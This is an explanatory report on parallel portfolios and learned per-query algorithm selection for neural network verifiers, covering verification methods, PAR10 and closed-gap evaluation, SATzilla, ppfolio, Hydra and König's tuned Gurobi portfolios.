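# Portfolios and per-query algorithm selection for neural network verifiers

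## What is being chosen, and how is the gain measured?

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a claim about its behaviour, and either proves the claim or finds an input that violates it. Engineers who want to use a network in an aircraft or a medical scanner would like a stronger guarantee than testing, which covers only the inputs tried. Deciding such claims is NP-complete, as König (2025) notes in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, so no known method stays fast on every case as networks grow.

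Running time also varies greatly from one claim to the next. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which describes the field's yearly contest, includes an example. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the contest, on 10,000 claims about each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim. Some runs ended within ten seconds, others needed several minutes, and 2,994 of the 60,000 ran out of time. The share of claims left unanswered was 1.32% on one network and 14.33% on another.

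A claim that one verifier cannot settle may be easy for another. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) note in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that verifiers use a wide range of techniques. They compared verifiers and found no single best one, either among those that run on CPUs or among those that run on GPUs. One response is to start several verifiers at once and take the first answer. Another is to predict which verifier will be quickest on a given claim and run only that one.

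### One query and its possible answers

Take a photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network's input is 3,072 numbers. Its output is ten scores, one per class, and the highest score is the prediction. Suppose the prediction is "frog". Now let every one of the 3,072 numbers move up or down by at most 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale and far too little for a person to notice. Does the prediction stay "frog" for every image in that small box? Researchers call this property local robustness, and König writes it as

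$$\forall x:\ \|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \implies f(x)=f(x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original photograph, $f(x)$ is the predicted class, $\epsilon$ is 1/255, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single number. Checking the images one at a time is infeasible because, even with only three options per number (a step down, no change, a step up), the box holds up to $3^{3072}$ images, a count with 1,466 digits.

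A *query* consists of one network, one property and one time limit; many papers call it an "instance". The frog query has a limit of 100 seconds. The numbers come from a VNN-COMP benchmark of 200 queries on two small vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches.

Verifiers read queries in a shared format, VNN-LIB, which states the negation of the property to be proved. The file therefore describes a counterexample, an input inside the box for which at least one of the nine other classes scores as high as "frog". *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) defines the format's formal meaning. A query is satisfiable if some input makes all the stated conditions true at once, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

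"Unsat" means that no counterexample exists, so the network is robust around this frog. "Sat" means that the verifier has found a counterexample image, which it must output along with the verdict. If 100 seconds pass with neither, the query times out and the user does not learn whether the network is robust there. Some verifiers also stop early with "unknown", or crash. For anyone choosing among verifiers, all of these count as no answer, and VNN-COMP scores them that way. A correct "sat" or "unsat" earns 10 points, a missing answer earns nothing, and a wrong one loses 150.

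A user can check a sat answer by running the network on the image the verifier returns. The VNN-COMP organisers do this, and in 2026 they required the submitted input to lie strictly inside the box. An unsat answer includes nothing comparable to rerun, and the organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Many verifiers also treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network runs in rounded floating-point arithmetic, so Roy and colleagues have whoever writes a query state explicitly when real-number reasoning is enough.

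### How verifiers go about it

An adversarial attack looks only for a counterexample. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common choice, starts from a point in the box and repeatedly computes which small change most increases the network's error, takes a step that way, and returns to the box if the step has left it. It often runs from many starting points. One misclassified image shows that the query is sat. If the attack finds none, the query remains undecided, because a stronger attack might have succeeded.

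Bound propagation, by contrast, tries only to prove that no counterexample exists. The main difficulty is that activation functions aren't straight lines. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph bends at zero. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign over the whole box behaves like a straight line there. A neuron whose input can take either sign is *unstable*. If its input ranges from −1 to 3, bound propagation draws a straight line above the bend, from output 0 at input −1 to output 3 at input 3, and another line below it. At input 0 the upper line gives 0.75, where the true output is 0. These lines let the method carry bounds through the whole network with little computation and get a guaranteed lower bound on the margin between "frog" and each rival class. If every lower bound is positive, the answer is unsat. Otherwise,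 the result doesn't settle whether a counterexample exists or the bounds are just too loose, since the slack in the lines builds up from layer to layer.

Branch and bound reduces that slack by splitting the query into smaller cases. It picks an unstable neuron and handles its positive and negative inputs separately. In each case the bend is gone, so the bounds tighten. According to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), a case with a positive lower bound needs no further splitting, and only the remaining cases are split again. Twenty unstable neurons can produce about a million cases, so the method's speed depends on how many it has to visit. For networks with only a handful of inputs, a verifier can split the input box instead.

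Another option is to hand the whole query to a general-purpose solver. In mixed integer linear programming (MILP, or just MIP), each unstable neuron gets an extra variable $z$ that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, its output $y$ must satisfy

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge x,\quad y \le uz,\quad y \le x - l(1-z)$$

Setting $z=1$ forces $y=x$, and setting $z=0$ forces $y=0$, which is exactly the ReLU. *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification* (Kareem, 2023) gives the usual objective, which is to find the misclassified image closest to the original within the ε limit. If the solver shows that no such image exists, the network is robust. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat the same question as logical constraints over numbers. The first SMT verifiers could handle only small networks, and both MIP and SMT solvers can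 use a lot of time and memory.

Finally, reachability methods start with a geometric set of inputs and compute, layer by layer, a set that contains every possible output. They then check whether that set touches the region where another class wins. The box around the frog is represented as a zonotope (a symmetric shape defined by a centre and a list of directions) or as a star set, which is more general and need not be symmetric but requires a linear program to optimise over. Exact computation with star sets gives a definite answer but takes more computation than a loose enclosure, which is fast but may be inconclusive.

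A *complete* verifier would settle every query it supports if it had unlimited time. Branch and bound on ReLU networks, MILP and exact reachability are complete; attacks and a single pass of bound propagation are not. With a limit of 100 seconds, however, a complete verifier can leave a query unsettled, just as an incomplete one can.

VNN-COMP 2026 gives a rough measure of how much simple methods can solve alone, because Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately plain tool that runs only PGD and then bound propagation. On the main track's 3,373 queries, SuperSimple gave 1,007 correct sat answers and 544 unsat answers, which is 85% and 27% of the totals for the winner, α,β-CROWN (1,182 and 1,982). The comparison is loose because the two tools ran on different hardware and SuperSimple had 14 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The share that simple methods can solve also depends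 on how a benchmark was built. The vision-transformer benchmark excludes images that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts and images that simple bound propagation could easily prove, so these methods have few queries left to solve there.

### Run several, pick one, or tune one

Most verifiers have parameters, such as which neuron to split first or how many cases to process together. One complete setting of these parameters is a *configuration*. Two configurations of the same verifier can differ in speed as much as two different verifiers, so each configuration counts as a separate algorithm to choose from.

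Tuning looks for the one configuration with the best total performance over a set of training queries, then uses it for every later query. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) point out in their survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* that there may be infinitely many candidates, since realistic programs have tens to hundreds of parameters, some of them continuous. Tuning needs no information about the individual query, but it has to compromise, because a setting that helps on small networks may hurt on large ones.

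A *parallel portfolio* avoids the compromise by running several verifiers or configurations at the same time on the same query and stopping the rest when one answers. It doesn't require predicting which will do best, but most of the computing goes into runs whose results nobody uses.

A *selector* computes features of the query, which are numbers that are quick to compute and related to difficulty, and a statistical model uses them to predict which algorithm to run. For verification, König suggests the number of unstable neurons and the margin by which the network prefers the right class on the unperturbed image. One common design, which SATzilla used for Boolean satisfiability, predicts the running time of each algorithm and picks the one with the lowest. Given queries $I$, algorithms $A_1,\dots,A_n$ and a performance measure $m$, Kerschke and colleagues define the general task as building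 a mapping $S$ from each query $i$ to an algorithm $S(i)$ so that overall performance by $m$ is as good as possible.

Some papers use "portfolio" more loosely. In *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018) use it for the set of algorithms that a selector picks from. Kerschke and colleagues prefer to reserve it for parallel runs, as this report does. The approaches can also be combined. A selector can pick three algorithms to run in parallel, which is a sensible hedge when its predictions are imperfect. A sequential schedule, which runs methods in turn with a time limit for each, can come before a selector or replace it.

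### Putting a number on the gain

Suppose there are three verifiers, A, B and C, and four queries with a limit of 100 seconds each. The times below are in seconds, and TO marks a timeout.

| | q1 | q2 | q3 | q4 | Solved | PAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | TO | 10 | 8 | 3 | 255.75 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 30 | TO | 3 | 277.5 |
| C | TO | 50 | 2 | TO | 2 | 513 |
| Virtual best | 5 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8.75 |
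| Selector choosing A, B, A, A | 5 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10.75 |

Averaging these rows requires a decision about how to count timeouts. A timed out on q2, so we don't know how long it would have needed. The usual convention is PAR10, the average running time with each timeout counted as ten times the limit. The limit here is 100 seconds, so a timeout counts as 1,000 and A scores (5 + 1,000 + 10 + 8)/4 = 255.75. PAR10 reflects both speed and the number of queries solved, but gives far more weight to the number solved. VNN-COMP gives no credit for speed within the limit, so A and B would tie under its scoring.

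The *single best solver* is the algorithm with the best average over all queries, here A. It represents what a user gets by installing only one verifier. Definitions differ slightly in which queries count. *ASlib* (2015), a library of benchmark data for algorithm selection, uses the best PAR10 over all queries in a collection, while Lindauer and colleagues determine the single best on the training queries, as a real user would have to. The *virtual best solver* is an imaginary selector that picks the fastest algorithm for each query and takes no time to choose. It scores 8.75, and no selector restricted to A, B and C can beat it.

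A real selector normally lands somewhere between the two. The one in the table is wrong once, on q3, where it picks A although C is five times faster. Its *closed gap* is the share of the distance from single best to virtual best that it covers:

$$\text{closed gap}=\frac{m_{SBS}-m_s}{m_{SBS}-m_{VBS}}=\frac{255.75-10.75}{255.75-8.75}=0.992$$

Here $m$ is average performance, measured by PAR10, and the subscripts stand for the single best solver, the selector and the virtual best solver. The closed gap is 0 if the selector performs the same as A, 1 if it matches the virtual best solver, and negative if it does worse than A. If computing features takes one second per query, the selector's average becomes 11.75 and the closed gap drops to 0.988.

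Such figures need careful reading, since several quite different things can produce a 0.99. A selector that picks A, A, C, A is also wrong on only one of the four queries, but that query is q2, where the mistake means a timeout. It scores 253.75 and closes 0.008 of the gap. Counting correct predictions is therefore a poor way to judge a selector. Lindauer and colleagues describe this in terms of weights, where a query counts for little if all algorithms take about as long on it and for a great deal if all but one time out.

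The penalty factor also changes the result. PAR10 gives running time little weight compared with timeouts, so a selector that spent 50 seconds computing features for every query would still close 0.789 of the gap in the example, because all four answers would arrive within the limit. If each timeout counted as only 100 seconds, the same selector would score −1.36, worse than always running A. Lindauer and colleagues mention industrial satisfiability problems on which some features take more than half of the time allowance. With 50 seconds spent on features, a query whose fastest verifier needs 60 seconds would time out.

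The closed gap also depends on whether one averages the times before dividing or divides for each query and then averages. On q1 and q4 verifier A is already the fastest, so the single best and the virtual best coincide and the per-query closed gap is undefined (zero divided by zero). The selector closes the whole gap on q2 and none of it on q3, so its per-query average is 0.5, while its closed gap on the averaged times is 0.992. The two results also differ on real data. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026), a study of route-planning solvers, reports 0.48 on the aggregate and 0.76 as a per-query average over the small subset without ties, for one selector scored by rank under a 60-second budget.

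The closed gap also depends on which verifiers are in the set. If C is removed, the virtual best rises to 10.75, exactly the selector's score, so the selector's closed gap becomes 1 even though its decisions haven't changed. (C's *marginal contribution*, the number of queries the set could no longer solve without it, is zero, because A or B solves everything C solves.) This dependence makes it hard to compare a closed gap for a set of three verifiers with one for a set of thirty.

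The closed gap also doesn't show how wide the gap was to begin with. In the 2015 competition that Lindauer and colleagues describe, all the tasks measured running time, and the single best solver's score was between 10 and 413 times the virtual best's. One 2017 task, which involved choosing machine-learning methods by the quality of their results, had a ratio of 1.02, so even a perfect selector would have gained almost nothing. These ratios leave out queries on which every algorithm timed out. Including such queries would shrink the ratios. If the example had a fifth query that none of A, B and C could solve, the ratio of A's score to the virtual best's would fall from 29 to about 2, since both scores would include the same extra 1,000 seconds. The closed gap would stay at 0.992, because the extra query cancels out of both differences.

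Kerschke and colleagues report that state-of-the-art selectors close 25% to 96% of the gap on combinatorial problems. The direction of the scale varies between papers. Lindauer and colleagues report the remaining gap, which is 1 minus the closed gap, so 0 is perfect in their tables. The organisers of the 2017 competition originally used the closed gap instead.

### What running everything at once costs

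A parallel portfolio of A, B and C on three processor cores finishes each query when its fastest member does, after 5, 20, 2 and 8 seconds. Its average wall-clock time, the time a person waits, is 8.75 seconds, the same as the virtual best. Because all three cores are busy throughout, its average CPU time is three times that, 26.25 seconds. This is still less than the average of 30.75 seconds for A alone, which runs for 5, 100, 10 and 8 seconds and gets no answer to q2.

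If the three verifiers share one core equally, each runs at a third of its speed. The queries now take 15, 60, 6 and 24 seconds, an average wall-clock time of 26.25 seconds, and the portfolio closes 0.929 of the gap. Kerschke and colleagues state the general rule that *n* algorithms on one processor take close to *n* times as long as the virtual best. A selector that chooses well avoids most of that overhead and saves more as the number of algorithms grows.

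Because of the time limit, sharing a core is riskier than it looks from the average. With three verifiers each running at a third of their speed, the portfolio answers a query only if some member would need less than a third of the limit, about 33 seconds, at full speed. Had B needed 40 seconds on q2 instead of 20, the shared run would have needed 120 and timed out. The portfolio's PAR10 would then be 261.25, slightly worse than running A alone.

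For these reasons König warns that the members of a parallel portfolio should together use no more computing than the single algorithm they compete with. A three-core portfolio should be compared with A running on three cores, if A can use them. Computing is harder to compare between real verifiers, since some need a graphics card and others only ordinary cores. VNN-COMP therefore lets each team pick from machines of equal cost, one of which has 64 processor cores and no graphics card while another has 32 cores and a card. The organisers also measured between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds of start-up overhead per run, depending on the tool, and corrected the time limits for it. Someone who runs a portfolio or a selector outside the competition has to wait through the start-up, and on a query like q3, which C settles in 2 seconds, ten seconds of it would matter more than the choice of verifier.

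## Where did portfolios and learned selection come from?

The question of which program to run on which problem is much older than neural network verification. John Rice, a computer scientist at Purdue University, gave it a general form in the 1970s. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a technical report that became a book chapter in 1976, described it with four sets, which he called spaces. The problem space $P$ holds everything that might need solving, and the algorithm space $A$ holds the available methods. The feature space $F$ holds measurements of problems, and the performance space holds the results one can observe, such as time, memory or accuracy. A function $f$ measures a problem, a function $p$ records how an algorithm performs on it, and $S$, the part someone has to design, picks an algorithm from the measurements. The aim is an $S$ that makes

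$$\|p(S(f(x)),\,x)\|$$

as large as possible over the problems $x$ in $P$. The bars stand for whatever rule turns several performance numbers into one score.

For the frog query, $f(x)$ might be the two features König suggests, and $S$ turns them into the name of a verifier.

Because $S$ depends only on $f(x)$, two queries with the same features always get the same algorithm. Take verifiers A, B and C and the queries q1 to q4 again, and suppose that q1 and q2 have identical features. A is best on q1 and B on q2, but a selector has to run the same verifier on both, and the best choice is B. Its average is then 22.5 seconds, compared with 8.75 for the virtual best. More training data won't lower that average, though a better feature might. Rice thought the form of $S$ (a threshold, a linear formula, a lookup table) was the most important decision and the one where theory helped least.

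### Running several at once

With a portfolio, there is no need to design $S$. Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997), in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, took the idea of a portfolio from finance, where an investor can lower risk by holding shares whose prices don't move together. Here the investment is processor time, and the risk is the spread of the running time around its average. They claimed that their method could combine existing algorithms into programs "unequivocally preferable" to any component algorithm, and tested it on an NP-complete problem.

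That claim depends on which algorithms one combines. In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, which dates from 1997 and led to a better-known journal article in 2001, Gomes and Selman (2013) worked out when a portfolio helps. Their test problem was filling in a Latin square, a grid in which no symbol appears twice in any row or column. The solver fills one cell at a time and backtracks when it gets stuck. Some of its choices are random, so its running time on the same grid varies from run to run. Gomes and Selman ran four versions of the solver 10,000 times each on an empty 20 by 20 grid and counted backtracks.

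Two versions stood out. One, Brelaz-S, was more likely to finish within about five backtracks. The other, R-Brelaz-R, was more likely to finish within any larger number. If $n_1$ processors run the first and $n_2$ run the second, the portfolio is still running after $x$ backtracks only if every copy is, so

$$P[X>x]=P[A_1>x]^{n_1}\cdot P[A_2>x]^{n_2}$$

Gomes and Selman used an equivalent formula to calculate the average and the spread for every mix. With two processors, the best choice was two copies of R-Brelaz-R. With five, replacing two of the five R-Brelaz-R copies with Brelaz-S gave a better average but a slightly larger spread. With twenty, running Brelaz-S on all of them gave the best average and the smallest spread, because at least one of the twenty copies was likely to finish early.

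Many copies of one algorithm can beat a mixture even when neither algorithm is better throughout. When one algorithm is better throughout, mixing in another gains nothing. One algorithm became better throughout as soon as Gomes and Selman filled in 20% of the grid beforehand, and they report that this was common.

### Why a long tail makes this pay

Running several copies of one algorithm helps so much because of how its running times are distributed. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given time shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that time grows. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) studied backtracking solvers and described their running times with distributions that can have an infinite mean.

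Suppose the chance that a run lasts longer than $t$ seconds is $t^{-1/2}$ for every $t$ above 1. Half of all runs finish within 4 seconds, but one in a hundred takes more than 10,000 seconds, and the average running time is infinite. If three independent copies start together, the chance that all three are still running after $t$ seconds is $t^{-3/2}$, so the first one finishes in 3 seconds on average. Even if the copies share one processor core and each runs at a third of its normal speed, that average is 9 seconds.

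If run times are exponentially distributed, however, three copies on three cores finish three times as fast as one copy and use the same total processor time. Running the three copies on one shared core saves no time.

Restarting uses the same effect on one core. If the solver in the example gives up after 4 seconds and restarts with new random choices, each attempt has an even chance of success, and the average total is 6 seconds. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, found that restarts effectively eliminated the heavy tail in practice. They also saw that on harder problems a noticeable share of runs were short and successful, and restarts rely on such runs.

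Real searches always end, so an infinite mean models how run times grow over the observable range. *Pareto-Like Distributions in Random Binary CSP* notes that heavy-tailed behaviour does not occur on all instances and tries to characterise when it does.

The calculation also assumes that the copies are independent. Two runs of a deterministic program are identical, so the variety has to come from different programs or configurations, and those may all be slow on the same query. If three verifiers always slow down together, running them side by side uses three times the compute and saves almost no time.

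### SATzilla: predict, then run

Much of this work concerned Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver receives a formula over true/false variables and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of a few conditions to hold, such as "x is true" or "y is false". Teams enter their solvers in a regular SAT Competition, which gave researchers a public test of their selection methods.

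*SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2008) describes a system that picks a solver for each formula. The system's 2007 version started from seven existing solvers and 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions. The researchers ran every solver on every formula for up to 1,200 seconds, then used 40% of the formulas for training, 30% for design decisions and 30% for the final test. They dropped the formulas that none of the seven could solve, about 32% of the total, so the test results don't cover them.

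A new formula passes through these steps:

1. *Pre-solving.* SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, without measuring anything. On randomly generated formulas a solver called March_dl04 got 5 seconds and settled 47.8% of them. SAPS, a local search method, then got 2 seconds and settled 28.8% of the rest. SAPS can find a solution but can never show that none exists, so its role resembles that of PGD in neural network verification. Xu and colleagues chose it partly because its running times had almost no correlation with March_dl04's.

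2. *Features.* If the formula is still open, SATzilla computes 48 numbers. Some are counts, such as the ratio of clauses to variables. Others come from running a solver for up to a second and recording how it gets on. The researchers started from a list of 84 features and removed the expensive and unstable ones.

3. *Prediction.* A separate model for each solver estimates the logarithm of its running time, so that a mistake between 1 and 10 seconds counts as much as one between 100 and 1,000.

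4. *Choice.* SATzilla runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, SATzilla runs the next one on the list.

5. *Fallback.* If the features take more than 60 seconds, SATzilla stops computing them and runs a backup solver. To choose the backup, the researchers took the formulas kept for design decisions, looked at those that pre-solving had not settled and whose features also ran out of time, and picked the solver that did best on them. Where there were too few such formulas, they used the best single solver.

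SATzilla's models are simple ridge regressions, which fit a weighted sum of features and products of pairs of features, with a small penalty on large weights. Some runs in the training data stopped at the 1,200-second limit, so their true runtimes are unknown. Recording them as 1,200 seconds makes hard formulas look easier than they are, and dropping them removes the hardest cases. SATzilla instead trains a first model with 1,200 recorded for those runs, uses it to estimate how long each would have taken, retrains on the estimates, and repeats until they settle. In an earlier comparison, this worked significantly better than either alternative.

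Solvers behave differently on formulas with and without a solution, so SATzilla also trains a separate model for each kind. It predicts which kind a new formula is and blends the two models' outputs. This prediction was right for 94% of random formulas but only 70% of handmade ones.

SATzilla predicts each solver's running time instead of just which one is fastest because some wrong choices waste far more time than others, as the wrong choice on q2 showed earlier. Because the predictions are imperfect, a smaller set of solvers can also work better. Xu and colleagues tried every subset of their seven solvers and kept only three for random formulas, since a solver that SATzilla often chooses wrongly can do more harm than good.

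### How well it did

The first SATzilla entered the 2003 competition and came second in two categories and third in another. In 2007, against more than 30 solvers, it won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. Local search solvers took all three medals on satisfiable random formulas. SATzilla07 had left them out of its main set because, if it chose one for a formula with no solution, the solver would run until the time limit without giving an answer. A later version predicted competition points instead of time, so it could include local search solvers and score them zero on those formulas.

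The researchers' own tests show the size of the gain better. They counted each timeout as 1,200 seconds, so timeouts affect these averages less than they would under PAR10. On random formulas, SATzilla was on average more than three times as fast as its best member. Its average time was about 45% lower on handmade formulas and 23% lower on industrial ones. Across all three kinds, it averaged 159 seconds against 389 for March_dl04 and solved 20% more formulas.

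The gain was smallest on industrial formulas, which come from real applications. Features also took the longest to compute there, averaging 14.4 seconds compared with 3.01 for random formulas, and some would have taken up to 1,200 seconds. The 60-second limit stopped feature computation on 19% of industrial formulas, so SATzilla chose a solver for those without any prediction.

Simpler selectors soon followed. Nikolić (2011), in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, called SATzilla complex and hard to reimplement or modify. His alternative finds the training formulas most similar to the new one and uses the solvers' results on those to choose one. He presented it as simpler and more efficient than SATzilla.

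### ppfolio: no learning at all

At the 2011 SAT Competition, Olivier Roussel's ppfolio ran a handful of good existing solvers in parallel and took the first answer. It computed no features and had no model, and the solvers exchanged no information. Roussel saw it as a naive baseline showing the least a portfolio should achieve, but it won several medals, including some gold.

ppfolio introduced no new solving method, so its medals came from differences among solvers that other people had written. A selector's gain over the single best solver comes largely from the same differences. To show that its predictions are useful, a selector therefore has to beat both the single best solver and a plain parallel run with the same computing resources.

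Predicting which program to run becomes more worthwhile as the portfolio grows and more programs share the same cores. Even on separate cores, programs slow each other down by competing for memory. *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?* compared choosing one algorithm with running several in parallel under this kind of slowdown, and concluded that selection was worth it, especially for large portfolios.

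### Building the members and tuning the selector

SATzilla and ppfolio both needed strong, different solvers. SAT had dozens after years of competitions, but many fields don't have that many. To address this, Lin Xu, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown, who had also worked on SATzilla, introduced Hydra in 2010. It creates the portfolio members from one solver with many parameters.

Hydra uses an algorithm configurator, a program that searches for good parameter settings by trying them on training problems. In the first round, the configurator looks for the setting with the best average running time. In each later round, it scores a candidate on each problem by the candidate's running time or the current portfolio's, whichever is lower, so a candidate gets credit only for improving on the portfolio. Hydra adds the setting with the best average score found and repeats the process until new settings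 stop helping or the budget runs out.

Suppose A is the first member and a configuration D solves q2 in 1 second but times out on q1, q3 and q4. On its own, D has a PAR10 of 750.25, far worse than B's 277.5, so ordinary tuning would discard it. Together with A, D brings the average to 6 seconds, while B brings it only to 10.75, so Hydra picks D. In the next round B adds nothing, because A or D is faster on every query. C still helps on q3 and lowers the average to 4. These figures assume that the best member is always chosen for each query. In practice Hydra needs a selector such as SATzilla to choose, and the real gain is smaller.

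Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown tested Hydra on local search for SAT, where good hand-written solvers already existed. It clearly beat the best individual solvers and at least roughly matched the best portfolios built from them. König has since applied Hydra to neural network verifiers.

The selector also has settings, such as which kind of model to use, which features to keep, how to treat timeouts and how long to pre-solve. AutoFolio, which Marius Lindauer, Hoos, Frank Hutter and Torsten Schaub published in 2015, uses a configurator to choose these settings too. It starts from claspfolio 2, which contains many selection methods, and searches for the best combination for a given set of training data. It significantly outperformed claspfolio 2's default on 8 of 13 data sets. Its average speedup over the single best algorithm ranged from 1.3 to 15.4 times, so the gain from selection still depended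 mostly on the data. Researchers have also tried AutoFolio on neural network verification queries.

Those 13 sets came from ASlib, the library whose definition of the single best solver appeared earlier. Each set, or scenario, records how long every algorithm took on every problem, whether it succeeded, the feature values and the time taken to compute them, the time limit, and a fixed division into training and test parts. A researcher can evaluate a new selector by looking up these results, without running any solvers. Running seven solvers on 4,811 formulas with a limit of 1,200 seconds per run could take up to 468 days of processor time. However, the recorded times depend on the machine that produced them, so a selector trained on them may choose differently from one trained on times from newer hardware.

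### Software verification

Software verifiers check whether a program can ever violate a stated property, and like SAT solvers, they have a yearly competition, SV-COMP. Its entrants use several kinds of portfolio. According to Beyer and Wehrheim (2019), in *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification*, CPAchecker won in 2013 with a sequence that ran one analysis for up to 100 seconds and then switched to another. Ufo and PredatorHP instead start several strategies at once. Selectors range from rules based on a few yes/no features to models that take the program's structure as a graph and rank the verifiers instead of choosing one.

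Beyer and Wehrheim thought that researchers had not yet studied such combinations systematically for software. Six years later, Dobos-Kovács, Bajczi and Vörös (2025) wrote in *A Portfolio-Based Solver for Constrained Horn Clauses* that about a third of SV-COMP 2025 entries used some form of selection or portfolio, citing the competition report. That share doesn't measure how much the techniques contributed to the results.

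Dobos-Kovács and colleagues also show how much a portfolio depends on its members. They translated logic problems into C programs and chose software verifiers to solve them. For checking number overflow, they chose only one verifier from a family of three, to keep the set varied. On problems with ordinary integers, a software verifier typically solved around 100 of 557, while solvers made for such problems solved 300 to 400. Combining the weaker verifiers in a portfolio does not guarantee that they will match the specialized solvers.

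### What doesn't carry over to neural networks

Computing features took little time for most SAT formulas, at three seconds out of 1,200, or 0.25%. On a neural network query with a 100-second limit, the same three seconds is 3%. Counting the unstable neurons also requires running bound propagation through the whole network first. A verifier starts with bound propagation anyway, so a selector can save time if the chosen verifier can reuse the result. Separate programs usually can't share it, so the verifier has to repeat the work.

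SATzilla's solvers all ran on CPUs, so their runtimes were comparable and it was easy to give each solver its own core. Many neural network verifiers need a GPU, and two verifiers sharing one GPU compete for its memory. A portfolio that mixes CPU and GPU verifiers needs a machine with both, and some of that hardware sits idle whenever the selector picks only one verifier. Runtimes from different machines also make poor training data, because the model may learn to favor verifiers that ran on faster hardware.

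Every SAT solver takes a list of clauses as input, and the basic features used for selection make sense for any formula. For neural networks, VNN-LIB standardises how the property is written, but verifiers support different layers and activation functions, so the set of usable verifiers changes from one query to the next. A selector can check support by rule instead of learning it from failed runs, but it still needs features that mean the same thing across architectures. An unstable ReLU neuron, for example, has no exact counterpart in a network with smooth activation functions.

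SAT solvers' answers are also easier to check than those of neural network verifiers. Anyone can substitute a proposed solution into the formula, and a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" can write a proof for a separate program to verify. In software verification, Beyer and Wehrheim describe machine-readable witnesses that help another tool confirm either verdict. Neural network verifiers can support a sat answer with a checkable counterexample, but they usually don't provide a checkable proof for unsat.

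A parallel portfolio is particularly vulnerable to wrong answers because it stops at the first answer it gets. Dobos-Kovács and colleagues found that one candidate, SVF-SVC, gave more wrong overflow verdicts than correct ones, and they left it out. They could do so because they had other tools' verdicts to compare with its own. Under VNN-COMP scoring, one wrong unsat cancels fifteen correct answers, so a fast but unsound member can easily lose a portfolio more points than it gains.

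## How is a portfolio built from configurations of one verifier?

Configurations of one verifier are easier to combine than separate verifiers. They accept the same queries and need the same hardware, and a configurator can keep producing new ones as long as it has compute time. But they share the verifier's bugs, so running several in parallel gives little protection against a wrong answer.

Matthias König, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn at Leiden University built portfolios of this kind for two verifiers. Their first result, on one verifier and one network, appeared in a 2021 workshop paper, *Speeding Up Neural Network Verification via Automated Algorithm Configuration*. König's thesis extends the study to a second verifier and two more benchmarks.

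Both verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus, pass their queries to Gurobi, a commercial MIP solver. MIPVerify first works out which neurons are stable over the input box, so that fewer neurons need a 0/1 variable. Venus splits the query into parts and uses dependencies between neurons to skip some of the cases. The developers of both tools focused on the formulation and left Gurobi on its default settings. König kept the formulation and tuned Gurobi, so his gains should add to those from better formulations.

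### Why one tuned configuration was not enough

König first tried ordinary tuning but found no single configuration that clearly lowered the average CPU time. One configuration solved a query 500 times faster than the default but timed out on another query that the default could solve.

PAR10 penalizes such a trade heavily. König's limit for MIPVerify was 38,400 CPU seconds per query, so a timeout counts as 384,000. Suppose the default needs 5,000 seconds on each of many queries. A configuration that solves one of them 500 times faster saves 4,990 seconds, but a new timeout on another adds 379,000, so it would need 76 such speedups to make up for one timeout.

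Tuning works best when the queries resemble each other. Most of König's queries were about the same network and differed only in the image, a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection. Even so, when he compared pairs of configurations on one of these networks, each was faster than the other on some queries.

### Step by step

König therefore turned to Hydra and adapted it as follows.

1. *Choosing the parameters.* From Gurobi's documentation König picked 62 parameters that affect performance. Some offer a few options, such as five settings for how the solver chooses its next step in a linear program. Others can take any value in a range. He fixed the number of threads at one, so that each configuration would use a single core. Venus needed an extra decision, because it adds its own cuts (constraints that shrink the search without excluding any real solution) and switches off several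 of Gurobi's cut parameters when it does. König turned Venus's cuts off so that the search could use all of Gurobi's.

2. *Setting queries aside.* For each MNIST network he drew 184 queries at random, using half for training and half for validation.

3. *Searching.* The configurator was SMAC. It fits a statistical model, a random forest, that predicts running time from the parameter settings, tries settings that look promising, and updates the model with the results. Random forests cope well with parameters that are a choice among options, and MIP solvers have many of those. Each SMAC run lasted 24 hours, and each round of Hydra had two.

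4. *Scoring.* Hydra's usual rule applied, so a candidate got credit only for improving on the current portfolio and lost nothing by timing out elsewhere.

5. *Adding and repeating.* Each round added one configuration. König ran four rounds, a number he chose to keep the experiments affordable.

6. *Discarding.* He then checked the portfolio on the validation queries and removed members that had not lowered total CPU time. Between one and four members could remain, and Gurobi's default could be one of them.

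7. *Running.* The remaining members start together on a new query, one core each, and stop when the first one finishes. König preferred this to a selector because a selector needs a lot of training data and sometimes picks badly.

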